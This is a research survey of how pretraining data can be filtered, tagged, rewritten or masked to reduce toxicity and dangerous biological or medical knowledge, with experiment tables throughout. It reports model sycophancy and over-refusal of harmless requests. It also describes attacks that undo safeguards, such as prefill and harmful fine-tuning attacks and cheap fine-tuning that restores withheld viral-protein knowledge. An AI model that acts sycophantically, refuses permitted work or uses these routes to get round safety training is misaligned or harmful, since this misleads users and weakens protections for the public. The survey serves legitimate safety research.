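Nobody can yet say what share of pretraining data should be toxic, and the 10% from the 4chan experiment is a poor guide. That setting used roughly 2 billion tokens of toxic text. If 2.1% of the tokens in a run of 23.8 trillion were toxic, matching the share of toxic pages in C4, the model would train on about 500 billion toxic tokens, and a filter that caught 90% of them would still leave 50 billion. Large models may therefore get more than enough toxic text to represent toxicity clearly after strict filtering if the amount is what matters, but strict filtering could still be a problem if the proportion matters instead. Li and colleagues varied the amount and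 the proportion together, so their results don't show which one matters.

A useful experiment would pretrain models with several rejection rates, then give them all the same post-training, including DPO to reduce toxicity. It would measure toxicity before and after post-training, and again after ordinary fine-tuning. Larger models would need separate tests.

The right amount also depends on who will control the finished model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply steering to every answer. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without steering. Without steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on ToxiGen. On this evidence, filtering out abuse is still the safer choice for a published base model.

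## Keeping harmful text but changing what the model learns from it

Filtering is still normal practice. Reflection AI, for example, removed sexual material and sensitive personal data from Beam's pretraining text and plans to add detection for specific harms. The main alternative is to keep harmful text in some form and change what the model learns from it. Developers can label the text, rewrite it, or include it as input without training the model to produce it.

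Online selection answers a different question, as the formula for a training step shows:

change in parameters = −η Σ w(z) ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ(z) is the loss on text z. Online selection sets the weight w(z) to 1 or 0, which determines whether the model learns from z. The methods in this section change the text or the loss to control how the model learns from it. A developer could combine them with online selection, but none of the researchers in the experiments below did. They used fixed classifiers and rewriting models to label or rewrite the text.

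### Marking each sentence as good or bad

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called conditional training. The researchers split training documents into sentences and scored each sentence for toxicity with Detoxify. They put a special "good" marker before each sentence that scored below a threshold and a "bad" marker before every other sentence, then pretrained a model on the marked text in the usual way. To generate text, they gave the model the "good" marker first and blocked it from producing either marker itself.

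Without markers, a model learns a blend of both kinds of sentence:

p(sentence) = p(good) · p(sentence | good) + p(bad) · p(sentence | bad)

With markers, the model learns good and bad sentences separately, and the developer asks only for good ones. Ideally, the output would resemble that of a model trained only on good sentences. But the model has also learned from the bad ones, including how a civil sentence can follow an insult.

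The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity of unprompted text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Plain filtering, which dropped the most toxic documents and repeated the rest to reach the same number of tokens, gave the second-lowest toxicity. The paper plots the score for filtering but doesn't list the number.

Both methods reduced general ability only slightly. After fine-tuning on GLUE, the ordinary model averaged 72.1, the conditional model 71.4 and the filtered model 71.0, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7. Conditional training did better than filtering at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering reduced general ability most in the paper's other two tasks, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for code. For toxicity, conditional training had only a modest advantage over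 filtering in these results.

Conditional training also made it harder to find prompts that drew abusive responses from the model. In a ten-round search using another language model, the best prompts found for the ordinary model produced responses with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. Toxicity was still rising when the search ended, so a longer one would probably have found prompts that produced more toxic responses.

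Detoxify both assigned the markers and graded the outputs, so the evaluation favours the method. The model can also still write toxic sentences, and anyone who has the weights can get them by prompting it with the marker for toxic text.

Korbak and colleagues also tried weighting each sentence by exp(R/β), where R is minus its toxicity. This barely reduced toxicity, and the GLUE average fell to 58.2, not far above the 53.4 of a network with no pretraining. With their setting of β = 1, even the most toxic sentence kept a weight of about 0.37, which helps explain why toxicity barely fell. The low GLUE average may be partly due to a batch size 16 times that of the ordinary run, which left far fewer training steps. The result is therefore weak evidence against weighting in general.

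### Safety Pretraining: rewriting, refusals and tags

Maini and colleagues combined several methods in their 1.7-billion-parameter models. They treated web pages differently depending on their harmfulness scores:

- They kept pages with a score of 0 as they were.
- A language model with 8 billion parameters rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the harm.
- Pages with scores of 4 and 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The team also turned these conversations into educational articles on the ethics of such requests, which they call moral education.
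- In the full version, the original harmful pages carried a special tag at random positions, equal to 5% of their length.

One rewrite turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The new version keeps the facts and adds an explanation of why they are terrible.

The tag works with SafeBeam, the generation method that drops the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Unlike conditional training, it doesn't need a marker for good text.

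Maini and colleagues added the components one at a time and tested each model after the same mathematics fine-tuning as before. The table gives the rates from their charts and, where they list it, the average score on nine ability tests.

| Pretraining data | Complied with harmful requests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pages | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
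| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | – |
| Moral education added | 23.0% | 42.9% |
| Tags added, with SafeBeam | 8.3% | – |

Filtering alone raised the rate, but every later step lowered it. The tags and SafeBeam together lowered it most, by 14.7 points. Rewriting lowered it by 10.2 points relative to the filtered model, and refusals by 8.5. According to the paper's text, moral education produced the largest gain and a final rate of 20.0%, but even that would be an improvement of only 5.1 points. The size of each gain also depends on the order of the steps, because a component added late has less harm left to prevent.

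The gain from the tags depends on how the model generates text. SafeBeam, a generation method, also lowered the base model's rate of harmful completions from 28.8% to 11.6%. If a company published the weights, a user could turn SafeBeam off.

Maini and colleagues also compared adding tags during pretraining with adding them only during instruction tuning. After mathematics training, the rate was about 8% for the model with tags in pretraining and 30% for the model with tags only in instruction tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning with tags doesn't remove what a model learned in pretraining. But the first model was also pretrained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education, while the second had ordinary pretraining, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from when the tags were added.

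Before the mathematics training, all the instruction-tuned models looked safe. The ordinary model complied with 1.6% of harmful requests, and the safety-pretrained model complied with 0.7%, or none when used with SafeBeam. The main benefit at this stage is that safety lasts better through later fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues later varied when this material enters pretraining.

The ability tests show no clear overall drop, but they are not very sensitive. The models scored barely above guessing on MMLU (27% to 29%) and no better than guessing on a five-option commonsense test (about 20%). Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 7.0% to 4.7% with the full set of rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. The table of ability scores has no entry for the tagged model. In a separate test on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, safety pretraining did not make the model less helpful.

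### When rewriting does worse than filtering

Rewriting unsafe text doesn't always work better than filtering it out. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared several treatments of such text in MedSafetyWorld, a medical test environment. The tests included one attack that supplied the beginning of the model's answer and another that fine-tuned the model to break its safety training.

| Treatment of unsafe text | Attack on the answer's opening | Fine-tuning attack | Accuracy on safe questions |
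|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Rewriting | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| Stricter filtering | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |
| Adding safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

Rewriting unsafe text in a safer form left the model easier to attack than filtering did. Stricter filtering stopped nearly all attacks but lowered accuracy on harmless questions by almost 20 points. Adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text gave the best balance between safety and accuracy.

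This seems to conflict with Maini and colleagues' result, in which rewriting improved on filtering by ten points. The results may differ because their rewritten pages discussed the harm, whereas simple rephrasing can keep harmful content and remove only the signs that it is harmful. The success of the reflections supports this explanation, but the two experiments also used different data and attacks.

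### Replacing toxic wording

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, aimed to replace toxic wording and keep the meaning. Their program works in three steps:

1. It gives a hateful text to a language model with 3 billion parameters and asks for a polite version with the same meaning.
2. A smaller model, trained on hateful text, runs alongside. If it finds a token much more likely than the main model does, the program makes the main model less likely to choose that token.
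3. The program generates several versions and picks one by giving equal weight to low toxicity and similarity to the original.

They then fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten texts. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and the models' accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 18% | 31.8% | 30.8% |
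| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 16% | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 16% | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 13% | 39.3% | 35.1% |

The reduction also extended to hatred of disabled people, which the rewritten texts did not cover. For GPT2-XL, that rate fell from 40% to 19%. (The paper's abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting rate as 42%, but in the results that is the score of two rival methods.)

The method harmed the models' writing more than their MMLU scores. The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B's output, measured by an unmodified copy of the model, rose from 7.5 to 18.4. The variety of word pairs in GPT2-XL's output fell by about half. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make text more formulaic.

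The experiment shows that the quality of the rewriting matters, since GPT2-XL's rate fell only to 48% when the team used the request for a polite version without the second model. There was no comparison with a model fine-tuned on ordinary clean text, so we can't tell from this experiment whether rewriting is better than filtering. Shao and colleagues present the rewritten corpus as suitable for pretraining, but they tested it only by further training models that were already pretrained.

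Keeping the meaning is also a questionable aim for hate speech, which can be just as hateful in polite language. Detoxify helped choose the rewritten texts and also scored the models, so any politely worded prejudice it missed would count as a success. Shao and colleagues warn that people could use such methods to make harmful statements look safe.

### Reading toxic tokens without learning to produce them

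Selective loss keeps the text unchanged but changes which tokens the model is trained to predict. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called SLUNG. A classifier labels the tokens of toxic sentences as high-risk. The model reads every token, but training doesn't apply the usual loss to the high-risk ones.

In the masked version, they don't count at all:

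loss = −Σ log p(low-risk tokens)

The other version, called unlikelihood, adds a penalty for giving them a high probability:

loss = −Σ log p(low-risk tokens) − Σ log(1 − p(high-risk tokens))

Suppose a page contains the sentences "He called her a worthless idiot. The moderators deleted his comment." The masked version trains the model to predict "deleted" in the second sentence but not to write the first. Predicting "deleted" is easier if the model recognises the first sentence as abuse, so the gradient from the second sentence improves how the model represents the insult. A page with nothing but insults would teach the model almost nothing, because it contains no low-risk tokens for the model to predict.

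The team tested this on OLMo 1B by repeating the last 1,020 steps of its pretraining. About 5% of the 4 billion tokens came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. One comparison model trained on all the text in the ordinary way. Another, representing plain filtering, trained on the same data with the toxic sentences removed from the Reddit documents.

Filtering did not improve the model's ability to recognise toxic comments. Ordinary training did, but also made the model's output much more toxic. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model and produced far less toxic text, though the original model's output was still the least toxic. The paper plots these results without listing the values. Each method had three runs, and the pattern held after instruction tuning.

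The masked version barely worsened general prediction. Perplexity on ordinary text was 10.82 or 10.83 for all the methods. On harmless Reddit text, it was 17.14 with masking, 17.19 with filtering and 17.91 with the unlikelihood penalty. These figures cover only a short final stretch of pretraining, and the team did not test SLUNG from the start of pretraining.

Korbak and colleagues did use an unlikelihood penalty from the start, and it reduced performance more. The GLUE average fell from 72.1 to 68.8, although the model was by far the hardest to prompt into producing abusive text. Their threshold seems to have been a toxicity probability of only about 0.0008, so the penalty probably affected many harmless sentences. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues also found that penalising sentences that were only possibly toxic slightly damaged the model.

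The shape of the penalty also matters. Coalson and colleagues added log p to the loss for toxic tokens, which keeps rewarding the model for making an unlikely token even less likely. Lowering a token's probability from 1% to 0.1% reduces their loss by 2.3 but the unlikelihood loss by only 0.009. This could be one reason their models became so much worse at predicting harmless text.

A second experiment showed more precisely what a model still learns with selective loss. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about fictional authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk tokens. The model used a name in 4.1% of its answers with masking and in 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With masking, it answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% before any fine-tuning. The model therefore learned many of the facts while rarely writing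 the names. This is useful if a model should understand insults without producing them, but it would be a drawback if the facts themselves were dangerous.

### Tagging a text instead of rejecting it

An online method could train on some harmful texts instead of rejecting them all. At each step, the program would score the candidate buffer as usual and train the model normally on the selected texts. It would also train the model on some of the unselected texts, with a "bad" marker added or their toxic tokens masked.

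A low utility score can't serve as the reason for the marker. OPUS gives low scores to harmless pages, such as the list of wedding venues, and a model that saw "bad" in front of them would learn that the marker means "unlike an exam question". The program therefore needs a separate toxicity score:

| | Low toxicity | High toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| **High utility score** | Train as usual | Train with a marker or masked tokens |
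| **Low utility score** | Skip | Skip most, and train on a few with a marker |

A fixed classifier would be the safest source for the toxicity score, because utility scores change as the model learns. A marker based on utility could label the same page "bad" early in training and "good" later. The program could still use the utility score to decide which marked texts are worth the computation.

Keeping toxic text should require little extra training if such text is rare. If 4% of texts are toxic, a buffer of 32 would contain 1.3 toxic texts on average, and adding them all to a batch of 16 would increase the amount of training by about 8%. Tagging and adding every rejected text instead would double the amount of training and cancel much of the benefit of selection.

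Developers could also use gradient scores to check whether the markers work. The program would put the "good" marker before each text in a small toxic set and estimate how a training step on a marked insult would change the loss on that set. The loss should barely fall if the markers keep the two kinds of writing apart. A large drop would mean the model is learning to produce abuse even when the developer asks for good text.

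A limited search found no experiment that combined online selection with tagging, masking or rewriting in this way. The closest existing method is Rho-1, which masks tokens as SLUNG does but chooses them by how much the model can still learn from them. Lin and colleagues tested how Rho-1 affects ability, so it is still unknown whether it also reduces toxicity.

Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it is easy to add and does little harm to the model's general ability. Their method adds documents about well-behaved AI and may not need filtering to improve alignment. Online tagging would be harder to adopt because it needs a new selection procedure, a reliable toxicity classifier and control over how people run the finished model. To be worth the effort, it would have to outperform a static filter followed by conditional training on the same text,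 with the same amount of computation.

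## Removing dangerous knowledge as a separate aim

Choosing pretraining data has worked best for keeping a model from learning dangerous facts. Filters have made models much worse at one subject while barely affecting their other knowledge. All the filters in these studies were fixed before training, so none of the results comes from online selection.

### Withholding biology that could help with weapons

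O'Brien and colleagues wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A developer can't monitor or withdraw such a model once people have copies.

The researchers built their list of suspect terms by having a language model extract technical vocabulary from about 15,000 research papers in an expert-curated collection. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. On a mixed set of test documents, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The optional classifier that runs after the list reduces these false alarms. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train one model.

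The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tested their weapons-related knowledge in two ways. In one test, the prompt included four possible answers and the model chose one. In the other, the prompt included only the question, and the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability was counted as its choice.

| Filter | Targeted test, answers shown | Targeted test, answers hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
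|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Term list, plus classifier in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either targeted test, so the filtered models showed almost no knowledge when the answers were hidden. When the answers were shown, they still scored about ten points above chance. Some of that margin may reflect test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues had removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, but other clues may have remained.

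General ability hardly changed. The higher average in the last row comes almost entirely from a seven-point rise on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. There is no obvious reason why removing biology would help with that, so the rise may mainly be due to variation between training runs.

The team also tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had withheld, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only after pretraining. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the targeted tests.

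Filtering offers no protection when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a research abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped in this case, and the two methods worked best together, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The research collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

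### Filtering single tokens

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, examines how precise a filter can be and how its effect changes with model size. They filtered medical content out of the training data and tried to preserve biology.

Filtering whole documents was wasteful, because only half of the tokens were medical in the 18% of documents that the classifier labelled as medical. It also left some medical text in place, since about 77% of all documents contained medical tokens. Filtering single tokens reduced medical ability by the same amount while harming biology ability less.

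They measured the effect as a slowdown in training. For unfiltered models, the loss on medical text falls with training computation C roughly as

L = k · C^(−α)

where k and α are constants fitted to the results. Suppose a filtered model trained with computation C_f has a medical loss of L_f. The formula gives the smaller amount of computation, C_b, with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The slowdown is C_f / C_b.

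For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold when a blank marker replaced each medical token. Both slowdowns grew with model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also reports that filtering scales favourably.

The 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller difference in model size, because computation in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model 84 times smaller, with some 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to rely on extending the fitted line beyond the data. It also doesn't mean that restoring the knowledge would take 7,000 times the computation.

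However, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, one gave an answer that listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. There was no noticeable drop in science and humanities subjects further from medicine.

How long the effect lasts depends heavily on the measure. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical articles until the models predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to reach that point as models that had an unlearning method applied after pretraining, but models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) needed only about 100,000 tokens to undo document filtering in a model with 1 billion parameters, again measured by loss.

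That is about 3,000 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used. The models and subjects differed, but much of the gap probably comes from what each study measured. A model can quickly lower its loss on medical articles by learning their style and stock phrases, whereas an exam question may depend on one particular fact.

### Protein models and the 80-dollar repair

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a less reassuring result in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies models trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and some already exclude viral data from training as a precaution.

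The team pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 and changed the loss on other proteins by less than 0.01.

The effect also grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

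However, most of the damage was to predictions about one family of viruses. In the largest model, that family accounted for about 78% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, and it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions about mutations had worsened. The unfiltered models performed best on this family, so filtering could reduce performance most there.

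Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, matching the unfiltered model's ability to predict viral sequences cost $47 to $79 and used less than half a percent of the pretraining computation. This cost was three to six times higher than for the 650-million-parameter model, so the ability might be considerably harder to restore in a much larger model. But the team trained only one model for each size and filter, and the largest was small compared with general language models.

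Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. This estimate doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who compared filtering with even weaker safeguards. Both estimates leave out the cost of obtaining the data. That cost is low for viral proteins because most sequences are public, but it could be much higher for specialised text that an attacker would have to collect and check.

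### Why knowledge and propensity might respond differently

In some experiments, such as the comparison with 4chan data, removing toxic text sometimes made the finished model harder to control. To reconcile their own results with these, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a filter can withhold knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A propensity such as rudeness or compliance, they suggest, needs no precise information, and a model can acquire it from little data or from ordinary text.

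They tested the explanation on two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of which was trained on filtered web pages. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. These results fit the explanation, although the models were small.

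*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on models trained on records of AI agents at work, some of which included harmful actions. Removing every harmful action only reduced the rate at which the trained model leaked information from 24.9% to 24.6%. Training on records written to be harmless from the start gave a rate of 15.5%. The tendency to leak apparently came from something spread through the original records that a filter for overt misconduct missed. A filter able to detect that material might have worked.

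Other results fit less well. Tice and colleagues and Coalson and colleagues both found that filtering improved the behaviour of their base models. But when Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI, filtering improved behaviour only marginally further, and this gain shrank after post-training.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. Its evidence includes work by Tice and colleagues and *Safety Pretraining*. In both, the largest improvements in behaviour came from adding, rewriting or tagging text, so they don't show that removing text works as well against harmful propensities as it does against harmful capabilities.

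Knowledge is also harder to separate than the explanation suggests. Fine-tuning the filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins restored part of its lost ability with viral proteins. A model can infer some of what a filter removes if the permitted data follows similar rules.

Filter quality could also explain part of the contrast. The biology term list caught 98% of the relevant documents in its test, while Perspective caught only about half of the toxic web pages in the expert-labelled set described earlier. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made their filter much less effective, so a toxicity filter that misses half its target might fail for that reason alone. A fair test would use equally accurate filters for both kinds of text and apply them to the same model's pretraining data.

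The explanation is strongest as an account of what someone needs to undo the filter. Qi and colleagues used ten examples, none of them toxic, to stop a model from refusing requests, which worked because the model could already comply. To restore withheld knowledge, an attacker generally has to find text that contains it or closely related information. Filtering is therefore most valuable where such text is scarce.

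### What an online method would have to add

OPUS's usefulness score would probably work against this aim. Dangerous scientific text is often well written and informative, and it resembles the university-level questions used to build the proxy set. A selector aimed at those questions could favour the papers that O'Brien and colleagues removed. As with toxicity, the selector would need a second target, built from dangerous text. It would also need a comparison set of harmless text from neighbouring subjects, so that it did not reject biology as a whole.

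Step-by-step selection would also need a rule for rejecting a text outright, instead of keeping a fixed share of each buffer. GREATS roughly halved the number of corrupted examples in fine-tuning. A similar reduction in dangerous text would leave about 25 times as much of it as a filter that catches 98%.

Rathi and Radford found that starting to filter 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective, so an online method would have to work well almost from the first step. But its scores come from the model being trained, which at that point has learned too little to separate dangerous biology from the ordinary kind. A classifier trained in advance can make that distinction from the start.

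An online method might therefore be more useful as an addition to a static filter. Glarou and Jaggi tested such an addition, though theirs suppresses knowledge instead of selecting texts. They first removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

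In the model with 1 billion parameters, this raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the medical loss from about 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million. The loss on general text was only 0.03 higher than with filtering alone, although biology was affected somewhat more. The advantage over filtering also grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining tokens, so anyone with suitable text could still restore the medical loss with little compute.

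Rathi and Radford point out that some text may improve a dangerous ability without mentioning the subject, so a subject classifier could miss it. They propose filtering by each text's measured influence on that ability. An online selection method could apply such a score to text that passes the static filter. To show that this is worth the computation, researchers would have to compare it with the static filter alone and measure how much fine-tuning each model needs before it can answer questions about the withheld subject.

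## Side effects of selection and who sets the target

Selecting text for one property also changes other properties of the training data. If useful pages tend to be formal, selecting for usefulness reduces the share of informal writing. Tests of ability can miss such side effects, some of which mainly affect particular groups of people. Whoever chooses the target also has some power over what a model will know and how it will talk. The evidence on side effects comes from fine-tuning, static filters and methods applied to finished models, not from online selection during pretraining.

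### Similar test scores, different behaviour

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, compared several rules for selecting fine-tuning data. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that already followed instructions and a pool of about 300,000 examples, including conversations, mathematics, code and refusals. Each rule kept 10% of the pool's tokens, and they ran each rule with three random seeds.

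One rule kept the examples with the highest loss, another kept those that an automatic judge rated best, and a third kept those that covered the widest range of topics. The researchers proposed "quality with a penalty" as a remedy. The model made a sycophancy error when it agreed with a false premise or a leading opinion.

| Selection rule | Task score | Refused harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Sycophancy errors |
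|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Highest loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| Quality with a penalty | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 25.2% |

The models produced by the loss and quality rules differed by only 0.8 points on the tasks but by 8.2 points in how often they refused harmful requests. A developer who looked only at task scores would have missed the difference in refusals. The loss rule had the worst side effects, since its model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than the random baseline.

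Zeng and colleagues attribute the changes to the examples each rule selected. Compared with the pool, the quality rule's examples included 68% more long answers and 47% more refusals, which fits that model's tendency to refuse more requests of every kind. The loss rule's examples agreed with the user's premise 31% more often, which fits the rise in sycophancy. But they also included 25% more refusals, and the model trained on them refused harmful requests less often. The number of refusals in the selected examples therefore doesn't predict the result, perhaps because it doesn't show which requests were refused.

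The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only the task scores have published error margins. For the other columns, the paper describes a test that resamples the three seeds and counts a change as real if the 95% interval excludes zero. With three seeds, the interval excludes zero whenever all three runs move in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in four.

It's also unclear whether the selection was online. The text describes scoring examples as training proceeds, but the published algorithm picks the whole subset once, using the starting model.

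The general argument still applies to pretraining. Selection multiplies each kind of text's share of the data, p, by a factor r. If a rule keeps one text in ten, r can be as high as 10. If it keeps half, as OPUS and GREATS did in their main experiments, r can't exceed 2. Online selection in pretraining may therefore distort the mix less than this experiment did, but either rule can still remove a kind of text entirely, making r zero.

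### A penalty for changing the mix

The remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose keeps the ordinary selection score but subtracts a penalty when the chosen examples differ from the pool in their behaviour. For a set of examples S, the program maximises

total usefulness + topic coverage − λ · ‖m(S) − m(pool)‖²

where m lists the average of each labelled behaviour, such as the share of refusals, long answers or agreement with the user. The setting λ controls how strongly the program protects the original mix.

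Suppose refusals make up 10% of the pool but 15% of the examples chosen so far. With λ = 10, the paper's step-by-step rule lowers the next refusal's score by 2 × 10 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 1. If refusals made up only 5% of the chosen examples, the rule would raise the next one's score by 1. The program can therefore still choose the most useful refusals without filling the set with them.

In the experiment, this kept nearly all of the quality rule's gain on the tasks and brought both refusal rates to within a point of the random baseline. Balancing topics alone reduced the change in answer length only from 12.3% to 10.8%, while the full method reduced it to 3.1%, so covering varied subjects doesn't guarantee varied behaviour.

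The penalty uses the pool's mix as the target, which is reasonable for a carefully assembled set of conversations but not for web text. If a developer added toxicity to the list of behaviours, the penalty would push the toxic share back up whenever selection lowered it. For pretraining, the developer would have to replace m(pool) with a deliberately chosen mix.

The paper also gives each model a single drift score, which should combine its changes in eight behaviours:

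D = √( Σⱼ (Δⱼ / σⱼ)² )

Here Δⱼ is the change in behaviour j relative to random selection, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of that behaviour across random seeds. The published scores range from 0.13 for the method with the penalty to 0.42 for the loss rule. By this definition, even a score of 0.42 would mean that all the changes together amounted to less than half the variation between seeds.

But the scores can't have been calculated as defined. The method with the penalty added 6.1 points to the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers. For D to be 0.13, the standard deviation of that rate would have to be at least 6.1 / 0.13, or about 47 points, which means identical runs would vary across almost the whole scale. The task scores varied by less than one point. The formula allows extra weights, but the paper describes them only as a way to make safety count for more. The percentages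 in the table are therefore better evidence, even though they lack error margins.

### Whose writing disappears

Selection can also affect who is represented in the training text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2 medium. One continued training on non-toxic comments, and the others changed or filtered the model's output during generation. The researchers then measured how well the models predicted harmless tweets.

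One of the methods, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Human evaluators also found that the models' writing deteriorated more after prompts in African-American English than after prompts in White-Aligned English.

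Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments that all four methods relied on. Annotators who didn't know African-American English often mistook it for abuse. Many genuinely toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier can also learn to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. The model and methods are now old, and none of the methods filtered pretraining data. But a filter trained on similar labels could make the same mistake, and it would remove the misclassified text altogether.

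*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four static filters that developers have used on pretraining data. Two are word lists, one of sexual vocabulary and one of slurs, and two are trained classifiers. The table shows how often each filter flagged sentences that mentioned different groups.

| Filter | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
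|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list (sexual words) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Hatebase list (slurs) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The paper concludes that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often, but for transgender people only the Shutterstock list shows a clear increase. That list matters because the makers of C4 used it to clean their corpus. It removes text that contains a listed word, whatever the sentence is about.

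The rates also don't show what share of all the sentences about each group a filter removes, because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. For example, the filters might flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another. If the Shutterstock list flagged 8 of the 10 and 48 of the 100, its rate would be 80% for the first group and 48% for the second, although it would remove six times as many sentences about the second. To measure the share removed, the researchers would have to divide by all the sentences that mention each group.

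Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this isn't the error rate on ordinary web pages. The students wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities but keep 22 others, including an escort advert, because removing them would make sex workers less visible. A more accurate classifier can't settle the conflict between these two aims, because someone first has to decide what the filter is for.

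Filters that sort text only into "safe" and "toxic" also discard useful text. Mendu and colleagues note that such a filter may flag a medical article on preventing suicide because it contains the term "self-harm". In FineWeb, a filter that removed pages discussing harm along with pages promoting it would discard nearly three informative pages for every toxic one.

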